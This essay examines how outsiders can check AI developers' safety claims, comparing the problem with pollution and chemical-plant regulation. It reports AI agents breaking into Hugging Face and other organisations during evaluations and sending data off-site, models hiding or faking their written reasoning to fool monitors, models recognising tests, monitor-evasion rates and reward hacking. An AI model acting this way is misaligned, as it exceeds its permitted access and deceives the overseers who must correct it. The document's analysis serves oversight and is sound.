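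Results like these can expose selective disclosure. If Google published the 2.3 percent for one of its models and said nothing about the 62.8 percent for another, readers of the tracker would see the omission. Gray Swan's own announcement is an example, since it names the OpenAI and Anthropic models with the lowest rates of reward hacking and none with high rates. Many readers learned of the poor results for Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash from journalists.

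Gray Swan has closer ties to the industry than a university laboratory would. It sells private evaluations to AI developers, and it built 12 of the 17 benchmarks with Nvidia. It says it pays for the public evaluations itself, keeps full editorial control and has a published policy on conflicts of interest. Nvidia's model did worst on prompt injection, which is some reason to believe this.

*Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) describes a competition that Gray Swan ran to test whether attackers could hijack AI agents without the user noticing. These agents are models that carry out tasks such as reading email and browsing the web. The 464 participants made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 frontier models, and every model failed at least once. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, and British and American government institutes helped design the competition.

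Outsiders can measure AI risk for released models. For some purposes, they can measure it better than Trucost could measure a company's pollution, because they test the product itself instead of estimating from an industry average.

Testers' results cover only part of the risk. A hosted model usually has filters that block some inputs and outputs, so when it refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, the tester may not know whether the refusal came from the model or a filter. If it came from a filter, the model itself may be able to answer. The developer can also change the model or its filters after the test, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. A tester who fails to produce a dangerous behaviour has learned only that their own methods didn't produce it. iAfrica reports that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakened under sustained pressure, so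 a tester who stopped sooner might have judged them sound.

The tester also knows only how often a model fails in the tester's own scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8 percent failure rate comes from 25 scenarios, which Gray Swan must have repeated or scored in fractions, since one failure in 25 would be 4 percent. How often the model cheats on its users' real tasks depends on what those tasks are, and OpenAI knows far more about them than any tester does.

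### What stays inside the company

Outsiders cannot test a model they don't have access to, and often they don't know that it exists. In August 2026 Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2" in a risk report. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company used it heavily for coding, autonomous tasks and generating data, and had no plans to release it. Anthropic also told Axios that it trains and tests many exploratory versions it doesn't intend to release. Nobody outside the company can say how many there are, or whether Model 2 was the most worrying of them.

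Even after releasing a model, a company may have a version of it without safeguards. According to a post by Anthropic, a generally available model has safety training, which shapes how the model behaves, as well as classifiers (programs that detect and block misuse) and monitoring. For some tests Anthropic switches off the classifiers and monitoring but keeps the safety training. For others it uses a "helpful-only" version without that training. The public normally sees only the fully protected version, but much of the argument about how dangerous a model could be concerns the other two.

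Developers also have logs, which record what a model did and often its written reasoning. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found six in which a model gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems, or about one run in 23,500. An outsider might run thousands of tests without seeing such an incident, and could not work out the rate without the logs.

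Logs also contain failures that did no damage. *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* (Brinsa, 2026) cites a September Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were reviewing tens of thousands of incidents in which models got past guardrails, broke out of test environments, hijacked websites or tried to avoid monitoring. Brinsa, a consultant, adds that many were failed attempts, some came from tests designed to provoke such behaviour, and most are not known to have harmed anyone. Outsiders would have similar difficulty counting a chemical plant's near misses. Safety engineers value records of near misses because serious accidents are too rare to learn much from, and AI developers hold most of those records in their field.

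Some of this secrecy is reasonable. A company that published exactly how it detects theft or misuse would help the people it is trying to catch, and logs may contain customers' private conversations. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) concludes that public transparency alone cannot settle whether a developer's safety claims are true, partly because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential. This supports giving some outsiders conditional access to the details, though the public would then have to rely on them.

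### Why internal use leaves so little trace

Kwon and Casper (2026) argue in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that much of the information oversight depends on comes from releasing a model. When a company puts a model on the market, users complain about it, researchers analyse it, competitors study it and journalists write about it, whatever the company chooses to publish. None of them have access to a model that only employees use. "Internal deployment generates no such signals," they write, and outsiders learn about it only when the company decides to tell them.

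They also think that the internal version of a model may be more dangerous than the public one. A company that trusts its employees can give them helpful-only versions. It can also let a model read private code, start training other models and get help from other AI systems. A public chatbot can do none of this on the developer's computers. Gray Swan could test the public version perfectly and still learn little about what the same model might do with those permissions.

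An AI model can affect the public even if its developer only uses it internally. Developers use their best models to write code and run experiments for the next ones. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, warn that a misaligned model (one that pursues goals its developers did not intend) could manipulate safety research, insert weaknesses into code, or corrupt the data that later models learn from. Outsiders who tested a later model might find the fault but have no way to trace its source.

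Kwon and Casper argue that regulators who want to look inside AI developers face a circular problem, because they need information to know what to ask for, and often can get it only by demanding it. They contrast this with nuclear power, where American inspectors work on site with live monitoring data, and with medicines, where companies must submit trial plans and results before they can sell a drug. Environmental regulators have also had an easier start, because anyone can see where a chemical plant is. A data centre is just as visible, but a visitor couldn't tell which models were running there.

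Kwon and Casper's January 2026 argument that internal deployment generates no signals holds as long as the model's effects stay inside the company. But an internal model can affect other people's computers, and then somebody outside may notice. This happened to Hugging Face in July 2026.

The other apparent exceptions are consistent with selective disclosure. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI revealed that an unreleased model more powerful than its new flagship, Astra, had produced a proof for one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. An Anthropic mathematician later used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Outsiders learned a good deal from these announcements about what hidden models could do, but the companies chose to share the news, and it was flattering. A company discloses selectively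 if it announces its hidden models' mathematical results but says nothing about their misconduct.

California and the European Union already require developers to report on internal use, but Charnock and colleagues found that neither set of rules specifies which details to include. They propose four groups of questions for developers to answer.

On capabilities, a developer would explain how its internal models relate to its public ones, give their scores on a few public benchmarks of AI research ability, and state what share of its internal computing the internal models use. On usage, it would list the kinds of task the models do, how long they typically work without a person steering them (seconds, minutes, hours or days), and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. On safety measures, it would describe its monitoring, say whether anyone had tried to fool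 the monitoring, and give the models' results on tests for misaligned behaviour. On governance, it would state which uses it prohibits, how many employees have access, and how it plans to respond to worrying behaviour.

Several of these questions call for a number, which makes a vague answer easier to spot. A developer commits to very little by saying "humans oversee our training process", but if it says "an expert reviews 40 percent of changes", readers can ask about the other 60 percent. Trucost likewise gave companies credit only for figures.

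Kwon and Casper define an internally deployed model as one available exclusively inside the organisation. Charnock and colleagues widen this to cover any model that does privileged work there, such as writing training code or generating training data, even if the public can also use it. The wider definition seems better for judging risk. A model doesn't become safer inside a company because customers can use a more restricted version, and under the narrower definition a developer could take a model out of the category by releasing it.

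Developers will object that answers would help their competitors, who could infer from a rise in internal computing that a new model was coming and speed up their own work. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing summaries and giving the details to regulators or to third parties bound by confidentiality. Developers could publish benchmark scores after each major update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that none of this fully solves the problem of embarrassment, since a regulator might object to a model working for days without supervision even if the company reported it discreetly. They reply that developers benefit from finding risky uses before an accident does. That is true of a farsighted company, and it would have been true of DuPont, which found PFOA in local water decades before the public did.

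### Who noticed, and who told the public

Over the weekend of 11 July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal security evaluation. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, and it reported the attack to the police, but it did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

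OpenAI did not know at first either. According to Willison's timeline in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, the company contacted Hugging Face on 16 July to ask about the breach, apparently without suspecting its own agents. On 19 July it traced an attack inside its own network and began cancelling the passwords and keys the agents had obtained. The next day it asked for help cancelling some that belonged to Hugging Face. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them, and OpenAI realised that the two companies had been investigating the same incident. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

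Two days later Anthropic began searching its own records for similar incidents. Within a day it had found three, the earliest from April, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations during evaluations. The company notified the organisations on 27 July and the public on 30 July. By then it had reached two of the three, and neither had noticed anything.

| | OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Anthropic's three incidents |
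|---|---|---|
| When it happened | Weekend of 11 July | From April |
| Who noticed | Hugging Face, within days | Anthropic, on 23 and 24 July |
| Had the affected organisations noticed? | Yes | No, as far as the two that Anthropic reached |
| Who told the public | Hugging Face on 16 July, and OpenAI, naming itself, on 21 July | Anthropic on 30 July |
| Delay from event to public | 5 days for the attack, 10 for the attacker's identity | Three to four months for the earliest |
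| Delay from the developer's discovery to public | 1 day | 7 days |

Both developers told the public fairly quickly once they understood what had happened, and most of the delay came earlier, when nobody was checking for incidents. Anthropic had the evidence for about three months before reviewing it, and it acknowledges that it and its testing partner could have reviewed the records more thoroughly and watched the evaluations in real time. It says OpenAI's disclosure prompted the review. Hugging Face's alertness may therefore have helped, through OpenAI, to uncover incidents at organisations that had noticed nothing, though OpenAI might eventually have found the link to Hugging Face without the public announcement.

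Like pollution, the incidents affected people outside the company and left traces there, but somebody has to recognise a trace before it can count as evidence. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the model put a malicious software package on a public registry. The registry's security system removed it after about an hour, by which time fifteen real systems had run it, but Anthropic's account gives no sign that anyone connected the package with the company. The traces at the other organisations were in private logs that researchers could not search. Satellites can observe an oilfield without the owner's permission, but researchers have no comparable way to observe corporate networks.

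After the initial disclosure, outsiders still depended heavily on the developers for details. By 29 July Hugging Face had published an in-depth report, while OpenAI had offered seven bullet points (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI (2026) had promised a technical report within weeks and said outside advisers were checking its understanding of events. The 37-page report came out on 26 August, 36 days after OpenAI first admitted responsibility. Two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis the same day, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026).

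Anthropic's explanation also rests on material that few people can see. The company concluded that its incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, mainly because the models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, and they treated the real systems as part of the exercise. It quotes the models' written reasoning in support. The case is plausible, and Anthropic included some unflattering evidence, such as an older model that recognised a real system and kept attacking it. But it promised to publish only one transcript, lightly redacted, and withheld the others to protect the affected organisations. It was also discussing a review in which METR would have access to all the transcripts.

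Anthropic also believes that the protections on its generally available models would have blocked the behaviour, and OpenAI says in its technical report that its production guardrails would have detected the Hugging Face attack as unsafe. Checking these claims would require rerunning the incidents with the same internal models and the safeguards switched on. Outsiders cannot do this, although they can test the safeguards on released models.

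According to Brinsa, OpenAI also disclosed on 25 September that its agents had sent data from internal training and testing systems to outside websites. The data included 53 images that ChatGPT users had uploaded, some of which were still publicly accessible when Axios covered the story. Anyone with the links could see the images, but a stranger who came across one would have had no reason to suspect that an AI agent had put it there.

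These cases can't show how often such incidents happen, because they exclude any that neither the developer nor the victim noticed. The Anthropic incidents suggest that victims may often notice nothing. The cases do suggest that the speed of disclosure depends partly on who notices first. When Hugging Face noticed first, the public heard within days and had a second account to compare with the developer's. When only the developer could notice, the public didn't hear until the developer looked.

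### What staff tell the press

Employees can reveal what no outside test would find, because they have seen the unreleased models and the internal arguments about them. They can also speak up before an attack has any victims to notice it.

Some researchers at AI companies have raised concerns publicly under their own names. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, announced his resignation on social media. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, as Fortune (2026) reported. He also said that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that many executives and senior researchers expressed fears in private that they toned down for the press. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, publicly agreed with Coxon, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could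 kill all humans* (2026).

If Coxon is right about the private conversations, some public safety claims are milder than the beliefs of the people who make them, and only insiders could know that. But his evidence is his memory of what colleagues said, and he can't observe the future he warns about any better than they can. Readers learn from him that informed people are frightened, which is worth knowing, but they don't learn what a particular model did in a particular test.

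The most detailed report so far, Mills's (2026) *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, appeared on 24 November and drew on more than two dozen unnamed sources. The sources said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been difficult, and sometimes impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Developers often monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes out before it acts. According to the sources, the most advanced internal models had hidden their reasoning entirely or written a misleading version to satisfy the monitors. Some employees thought these problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

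No outside test could have produced that information, and the number of sources makes it unlikely that one disgruntled employee invented it. But outsiders can check little in the report, because it contains no test results and no details about which models hid their reasoning or how often. The sources probably aren't a fair sample of staff either, because employees satisfied with their company's safety work have less reason to call a journalist. Some sources worked outside the two companies.

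The companies' replies did not settle the matter. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models* noted that the report included no response from executives to the specific allegation that they would put profits first. Representative Greg Casar of Texas said that the public deserved to hear directly from the employees.

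Warnings from AI companies' staff can also be suspected of being marketing, a problem with no close parallel in pollution. A chemical company gains nothing when its employees say that its waste is extraordinarily toxic, but when an AI company's employees say that its unreleased model is too powerful to control, the claim that it is powerful may appeal to investors and customers. Coxon anticipated this suspicion and denied that his warning was a marketing stunt. His resignation makes the denial more credible than it would be from a serving executive, but readers cannot rule out a marketing motive for anonymous sources.

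Whether outsiders learn of risks also depends on whether employees can speak safely. According to Kwon and Casper, California's frontier AI law protects certain employees who report risks, but New York's equivalent includes no such protection. Staff may also raise concerns internally without result. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures, lists a New York Times article about the Hugging Face attack whose headline accuses OpenAI of ignoring employees' warnings that its security was inadequate.

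Mills reports that researchers also disagree about whether companies should stop releasing their most advanced models and use them only internally. Some of her sources see this as a solution, because the public could not misuse models it could not access. Gray Swan and every other outside tester would also lose access. Public test results might then look steadily better because testers had only older and weaker models to test, and employees might remain almost the only independent source of information about the strongest ones.

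## Safety claims about harm that has not happened

An inspector with every log, every unreleased model and every employee's testimony could check what a developer's models did in last month's tests, but could not check a claim that those models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe next year, because next year's events have not happened yet.

Pollution reports mostly concern the past. When a plant reports that it released 40 tonnes of ammonia last year, some definite quantity did leave the site, and investigators can try to estimate it years later from purchase records, monitors or samples. Their estimate may be poor, but better evidence brings it closer to the true figure. There is no such figure against which to check a judgment that catastrophe is unlikely. The judgment also leaves open that a catastrophe will happen, since unlikely events sometimes do.

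A quiet year is therefore weak evidence. Suppose one analyst puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 percent a year and another puts it at 10 percent, and a reader starts out thinking that they are equally likely to be right. The optimist expected a quiet year with probability 0.99 and the pessimist with probability 0.90. After one quiet year, the reader's confidence in the optimist should be:

**0.99 / (0.99 + 0.90) = 0.52**

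Ten years without a catastrophe would raise the reader's confidence in the optimist only to 72 percent. A catastrophe would leave the reader 91 percent confident in the pessimist, but that evidence would come too late to be useful.

The ten-year figure also assumes that the risk stays the same. Anthropic published system cards for new models on 24 July, 1 September and 22 September 2026, so a year without a disaster is mostly evidence about models that newer ones have already overtaken. The blogger thezvi argues in *Claude Opus 4.8* that capabilities are improving faster than alignment methods, so the risk keeps rising, and that the absence of a disaster so far offsets this only modestly. Nobody can confirm that the risk is rising, but the evidence would still be mostly about older models even if the risk were flat.

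Outsiders or users can check many safety claims soon after a model is released. If a developer claims that its model refuses 95 percent of dangerous requests, outsiders can test that right away, and users soon notice failures that happen every day. Claims about harms that are both rare and severe are harder to check, and safety frameworks mostly concern these harms.

### Goods whose quality buyers never learn

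Economists call something a credence good if buyers cannot judge its quality even after using it. Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the term in 1973, and one of their examples was appendix removal. A patient who feels well afterwards still doesn't know whether the appendix was diseased. By contrast, a shopper can see a shirt's colour before buying it and learn how tinned fish tastes by eating it.

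A car's emissions are a credence good for its driver, who could own a diesel Volkswagen for years without learning what came out of the exhaust. A seller of such goods can overstate their quality without losing customers, so buyers need someone else to check it. The West Virginia team had the equipment to measure the cars' emissions.

A claim that an AI model poses little risk of catastrophe is harder to judge than either example. A surgeon who removes an appendix can see whether it was diseased. Anthropic and OpenAI know far more about their models than outsiders do, but they do not know the true probability of a catastrophe, so an honest developer could be badly wrong. It would also be difficult to tell a sincerely optimistic developer from one that skewed its judgment to suit a release date, since there may be no internal document like DuPont's files to show which it was.

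Outside experts can still examine the reasoning. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examines the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on the danger that AI systems will take over AI research. The reviewers had seen five passages omitted from the public version and a draft of an internal review, and Anthropic had answered more than two dozen of their questions. They found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was "very low", though the risk might have been very low anyway. In October, according to a heading in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the method of a risk report but still affirmed that the risk was low.

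### What a thousand clean tests can show

Developers often support a claim about rare harm with a test in which nothing went wrong. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 tests for some dangerous behaviour and never sees it. If the model fails with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of a perfectly clean record is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. Statisticians usually ask how large p could be before a clean record would have had less than a 5 percent chance:

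**(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003**

At 95 percent confidence, the test is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.3 percent. If people used the model 10 million times, that rate would produce about 30,000 failures. Dividing three by the number of runs without a failure gives a good approximation of the upper limit.

| Clean runs | Highest failure rate compatible with them | Failures at that rate in 10 million uses |
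|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 3% | about 300,000 |
| 1,000 | about 0.3% | about 30,000 |
| 10,000 | about 0.03% | about 3,000 |
| 30 million | about 0.00001% | about 1 |

These are upper bounds, and the true rate could be zero. But a model with a rare but real problem is also likely to have a clean test record. Anthropic's logs showed six intrusions in 141,006 runs, and at that rate a test of 1,000 runs would have no intrusions about 96 percent of the time.

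A test in which a model does no harm can be strong evidence that it is safer than another model but weak evidence that it is safe. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test built from the hardest tasks in the evaluation during which OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Each model had an opportunity to compromise the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried to do so in 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did.

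OpenAI did not state in the text of the post how many tests it ran. If it ran only 20, a model that behaved like Sol would almost never get through them without an attempt, so Astra must behave differently in this setting. But 20 tests without an attempt would still be compatible with a failure rate as high as 14 percent. OpenAI noted that the figures describe behaviour in tests with its cyber safeguards off, not in normal use.

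All these ceilings depend on the tests resembling real use. If users request tasks that the tests never included, 1,000 clean runs put no ceiling on failures in those tasks.

### When the model can tell that it is a test

AI models can often tell a test from real use. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, the runs in which it recognised one are not evidence of how it behaves in real use. With 900 of the 1,000 runs recognised as tests, only 100 would count, and the ceiling on the failure rate would rise from 0.3 percent to 3 percent. A model may behave the same way whether or not it recognises a test, but the developer has to show that separately.

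*Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (Ferrara, 2026) compares this problem with the enforcement of vehicle-emissions law. In that law, a defeat device is a component like Volkswagen's software, which recognised the test and altered the result. Ferrara wants AI governance to adopt the term because it comes with established methods. Investigators compare laboratory results with results on the road, and the law provides for strict liability (the manufacturer is responsible whether or not it meant to break the rules), surveillance after sale, and legal standing for third parties.

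The comparison works well for behaviour that occurs often enough for outside testers to catch. If a catastrophe might happen only once in many years, they can't check a test result against real use. Investigators would have to wait for the event, or build a more realistic test and hope that the model didn't recognise that one as a test too.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, reported elevated evaluation awareness, though less than in some other recent models. Anthropic's main countermeasure was to test the model in real computing environments with the company's own code, using sessions that offered especially good opportunities to undermine the company. It thought it unlikely that evaluation awareness had significantly undermined its conclusions. A few weeks later, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) listed as a limitation of its assessment that evaluation awareness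 "may be more prevalent than we believe". The two statements are consistent, but a reader who saw only the system card would be more reassured.

*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a LessWrong post about an earlier model, criticises the "very low" rating of alignment risk partly on these grounds. It also objects that Anthropic's alignment tests used very similar models as judges. The post concludes that the reassurance goes beyond the evidence in places, but not that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

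Evaluation awareness may be harder to detect in newer models. Researchers look for it partly by reading a model's written reasoning. Anthropic reported in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, that the model was among the best it had tested at controlling what its reasoning contains. (The two names refer to one model, and Mythos has looser safeguards for approved users.) Anthropic treated this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

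### "Cannot rule out"

OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, rates a model's cyber capability as Critical if the model can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real-world critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. A model also reaches this level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

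On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for Astra, then an upcoming model. By 18 August, it wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) of "preliminary evidence" that Astra might meet the threshold. On 1 September, it announced that it believed Astra met the threshold.

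The August statement described the limits of OpenAI's knowledge, so only evidence that the company had already settled whether Astra posed the danger could have shown it to be wrong. Even if Astra had later proved mediocre, OpenAI could truthfully have said in early August that it was unable to rule the danger out. OpenAI also said it was pausing internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and an auditor could check whether it had paused that work.

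The September statement was much more open to challenge. OpenAI reported that Astra had scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known flaws into attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws during training, the company built a second test from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two unknown flaws, which OpenAI was reporting to the software's maintainers. In expert-led assessments, Astra also built a chain of attacks that broke out of a protected browser, and another that took full control of an operating system from an ordinary user's account.

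The software's maintainers can confirm whether the flaws are real, and another team with the same access could try to repeat the attacks. A sceptic could also object that the definition requires "many" well-protected systems, while OpenAI described one browser and one operating system in detail. OpenAI did not say how many would be enough.

It is easier to show that a model is dangerous than that it is safe. A few working attacks are strong evidence of danger, while failed attacks may reflect only the limits of the testers' methods. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 in the lower of its two cyber tiers and wrote that it had not yet seen the model develop new kinds of attack. One such attack would overturn that judgment, which no number of failed attempts could prove.

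In the same September post, OpenAI also said it believed that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", a claim on which the release depended. In support, it reported that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of attempts to get round its cyber restrictions, compared with 59 percent for Sol, and that classifiers and monitoring would provide further protection. The refusal figures can be checked, but "sufficiently" sets no measurable threshold. A severe attack carried out with Astra would embarrass OpenAI but would not strictly refute the claim, which allows for some remaining risk. A year without a known attack might reflect good safeguards, a lack of capable attackers, or attacks that nobody traced to the model.

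### From "very low" to "low"

In 2026 Anthropic raised one of its risk ratings, the one for catastrophic harm from misaligned models, from "very low" to "low". The Opus 5 card of 24 July gave the rating as "very low", though higher than for models before Claude Mythos Preview, a model from earlier in the year. The August risk report made the change, and the Mythos 5.1 card of 1 September and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, kept the new rating.

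Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after the disclosures about its models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations, but added that its arguments probably still supported the lower rating. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* summarises this as uncertainty and not new evidence, which seems to understate the evidence slightly. Anthropic had learned that models could break into real organisations while its own logs went unexamined for months. That is a good reason to trust its own assessments less, even if the models' motives were harmless. The review was also incomplete. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, another LessWrong post, when Anthropic published the rating it had not yet read the transcripts of a separate incident that the UK's AI Security Institute had reported.

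As a result, the rating now combines how dangerous Anthropic thinks its models are with how much it trusts its own judgment. Readers who see "low" can't tell how much each factor contributed.

Readers also can't tell how far apart "low" and "very low" are, because Anthropic gives no probabilities in the sections of the two cards that set out the rating. Suppose, for illustration, that "very low" meant one chance in 10,000 a year and "low" one in 1,000. Someone who relied only on whether a catastrophe had happened would need about 3,300 years without one before that record became 20 times more likely under the smaller figure than under the larger. A mistake in another card suggests that the words mean little to a reader without the reasoning. On 25 June Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of its card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which had described alignment risk as "low" while the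 body of the card had "very low".

In July, a catastrophe would have cast serious doubt on the "very low" rating without disproving it, since very unlikely events do occur. Without a catastrophe, critics have to challenge the claims on which the rating depends, some of which can be checked against evidence. The first of the eight main claims in Anthropic's argument is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning skill at doing harmful things without detection. On one test of this, called LinuxArena, Mythos 5.1 evaded the monitor in 22 percent of attempts when it did not write out its reasoning and 13.9 percent when it did. Mythos Preview had evaded an older, weaker monitor in 15 percent of attempts.

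Anthropic concluded that the claim was not significantly weaker than before, because its monitoring had improved as well. A critic could reply that 22 percent is already too high, or that attackers will find the better instructions sooner than Anthropic's testers do. Both objections concern a measurement that another laboratory could repeat with the same model and monitor. Critics have much less to examine in other claims in the chain, such as the claim that the company's list of ways things could go wrong is sufficient. An omission from such a list is hard to spot until something happens that nobody had listed.

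Safety claims about harm that has not happened are easier to test when the developer states in advance what evidence would decide them. Anthropic uses an internal evaluation, CoBench, to see whether a model can find the causes of real problems that its engineers have solved. It thinks that a model able to replace its research staff should score at least 85 percent. Mythos 5.1 scored below that, which Anthropic counted as evidence against replacement. If the model had scored 90 percent, Anthropic would have had to explain the result.

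The company's threshold for automated research also includes a doubling of the pace of progress because of AI, and that number has already made a dispute possible. In November, thezvi argued in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the company could not confidently place itself below the threshold, citing a METR estimate that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. The estimate concerned a somewhat different internal model, so it doesn't settle the matter. For the threshold on new biological weapons, by contrast, thezvi complains that scores keep rising and nobody outside knows what score would count as crossing it.

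### Worst-case scenarios at chemical plants

Assessing the risk of an industrial accident is the closest environmental counterpart to these judgments. A plant that has never had a serious leak may still hold enough chlorine to kill people miles away, and its emissions reports would not show that danger.

Congress dealt with accidents separately, in the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act. These led EPA to require a risk management plan from any plant that held more than a set quantity of certain dangerous chemicals. The first plans were due in June 1999, and roughly 15,000 plants filed them. Each plan had to include a worst-case scenario, and EPA set most of its terms. For a toxic gas, the plant had to assume that its largest single vessel or pipe failed and that the contents escaped within ten minutes, in still weather that would keep the cloud together. The plant could count passive barriers,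 such as a wall around a tank, but could not assume that a shut-off valve would work or an operator would react in time.

The plant then calculated how far the cloud would travel before it thinned to a concentration that most people could survive without lasting injury. It drew a circle of that radius and estimated how many people lived inside. The plan also covered a more likely accident scenario, the plant's accident history over the previous five years, and its measures to prevent new accidents.

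Outsiders can check the worst-case scenario without waiting for an accident because it does not include a probability. Two engineers who know the size of the tank and use EPA's tables should arrive at about the same distance. The drawback is that a carefully run plant and a carelessly run one with identical tanks report identical circles. Safety engineers distinguish hazard, the damage something could do, from risk, which combines hazard with likelihood, and the circle shows only the hazard.

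OpenAI's statement that Astra is Critical mostly describes a hazard, while its statement that its safeguards are sufficient and Anthropic's use of "low" describe risks. The chemical plans suggest that outsiders can make more use of a hazard claim than a risk claim, provided that someone other than the company specifies the scenario. AI developers already do part of a hazard assessment when they test models with the safeguards off. But each developer chooses its own tests, and no table converts an ExploitBench score into a number of people harmed the way EPA's tables convert a tank of chlorine into a distance.

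EPA had intended to put the plans on the internet. Security agencies and the chemical industry objected that terrorists could use the worst-case scenarios to rank plants by the number of people nearby. In August 1999, weeks after the first plans arrived, Congress passed the Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act. It exempted the scenarios from freedom-of-information requests for at least a year while the government studied the danger. Rules issued in 2000 let the public read the scenarios on paper in federal reading rooms, for up to ten plants a month, and take notes but not copies. Emergency planners kept their access, and the rest of each plan remained public. The Act also required most plants to hold a public meeting about what their plans meant for local people.

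AI developers can fairly withhold some information for the same reason. The 1999 restriction differs from a developer's redactions mainly in who decided. Congress chose which part to withhold, the choice applied to every plant, and residents knew where to go if they wanted the information. Anthropic decides what to redact from its own public risk reports. Its redactions include many of its indicators of how fast AI is accelerating its research, and the Opus 5 card gave competition as a reason for publishing little about them. METR's access to redacted passages is the closest equivalent to a reading room, but Anthropic chooses who gets access.

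Even a well-specified worst case covers only the hazards that somebody thought to include. In April 2013 a fertiliser depot in West, Texas, caught fire and exploded, killing 15 people. The company had filed a risk management plan with EPA that dealt with an ammonia leak, but the explosion came from ammonium nitrate, which was not on EPA's list of chemicals requiring such a plan.

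## The missing list of evaluations

EPA's list of dangerous chemicals omitted ammonium nitrate, but AI has no equivalent list at all, so a reader of a system card can't tell what fraction of the important evaluations it contains. The card's length doesn't help much. Google's safety report for its Gemini 4 Argon model runs to 217 pages, according to thezvi, but a report that long can still leave out important tests.

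### One system card, two verdicts

Suppose a developer publishes a system card with six evaluations. They test whether the model refuses dangerous requests, whether users can trick it into dropping its restrictions (jailbreaking), whether it makes up facts (hallucination), whether it tells users what they want to hear (sycophancy), whether it is biased against some groups, and how well it can attack computer systems. All six results are accurate. To check whether the card is selective, an outsider could try the 2016 greenwashing score, which is the share of the items that the card covers minus the share of the danger that it covers.

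One analyst worries mainly about catastrophes. Her reference list has eight items: the six on the card, help with biological weapons, and sabotage, meaning attempts by a model to undermine its developer's safety work. She gives each of the two missing items a quarter of the total weight, so the six reported ones share the other half:

**score = 6/8 − 0.50 = 0.25**

By her list the developer was almost as selective as the imaginary railway, which scored 0.30.

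Another analyst worries more about everyday harm to users. His list has 15 items, the same eight and seven others, such as privacy, child safety and bad medical advice. He gives biological weapons and sabotage 5 percent of the weight each and the seven extra items 30 percent between them, which leaves 60 percent for the six on the card:

**score = 6/15 − 0.60 = −0.20**

Now the developer seems to favor reporting the most important items. The card omits nine items from his list and only two from hers, yet it looks more candid when judged against his, because the score depends on how important the omitted items are relative to how many there are.

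The first analyst could change her result without changing her view of any danger. If she split biological weapons into four items, one for each stage of an attack, her list would have 11 items and the six reported ones would still carry half the weight.

| Reference list | Items on the list | Share of items reported | Share of weight reported | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophes | 8 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
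| Catastrophes, with biological weapons split into four | 11 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Everyday harm | 15 | 0.40 | 0.60 | −0.20 |

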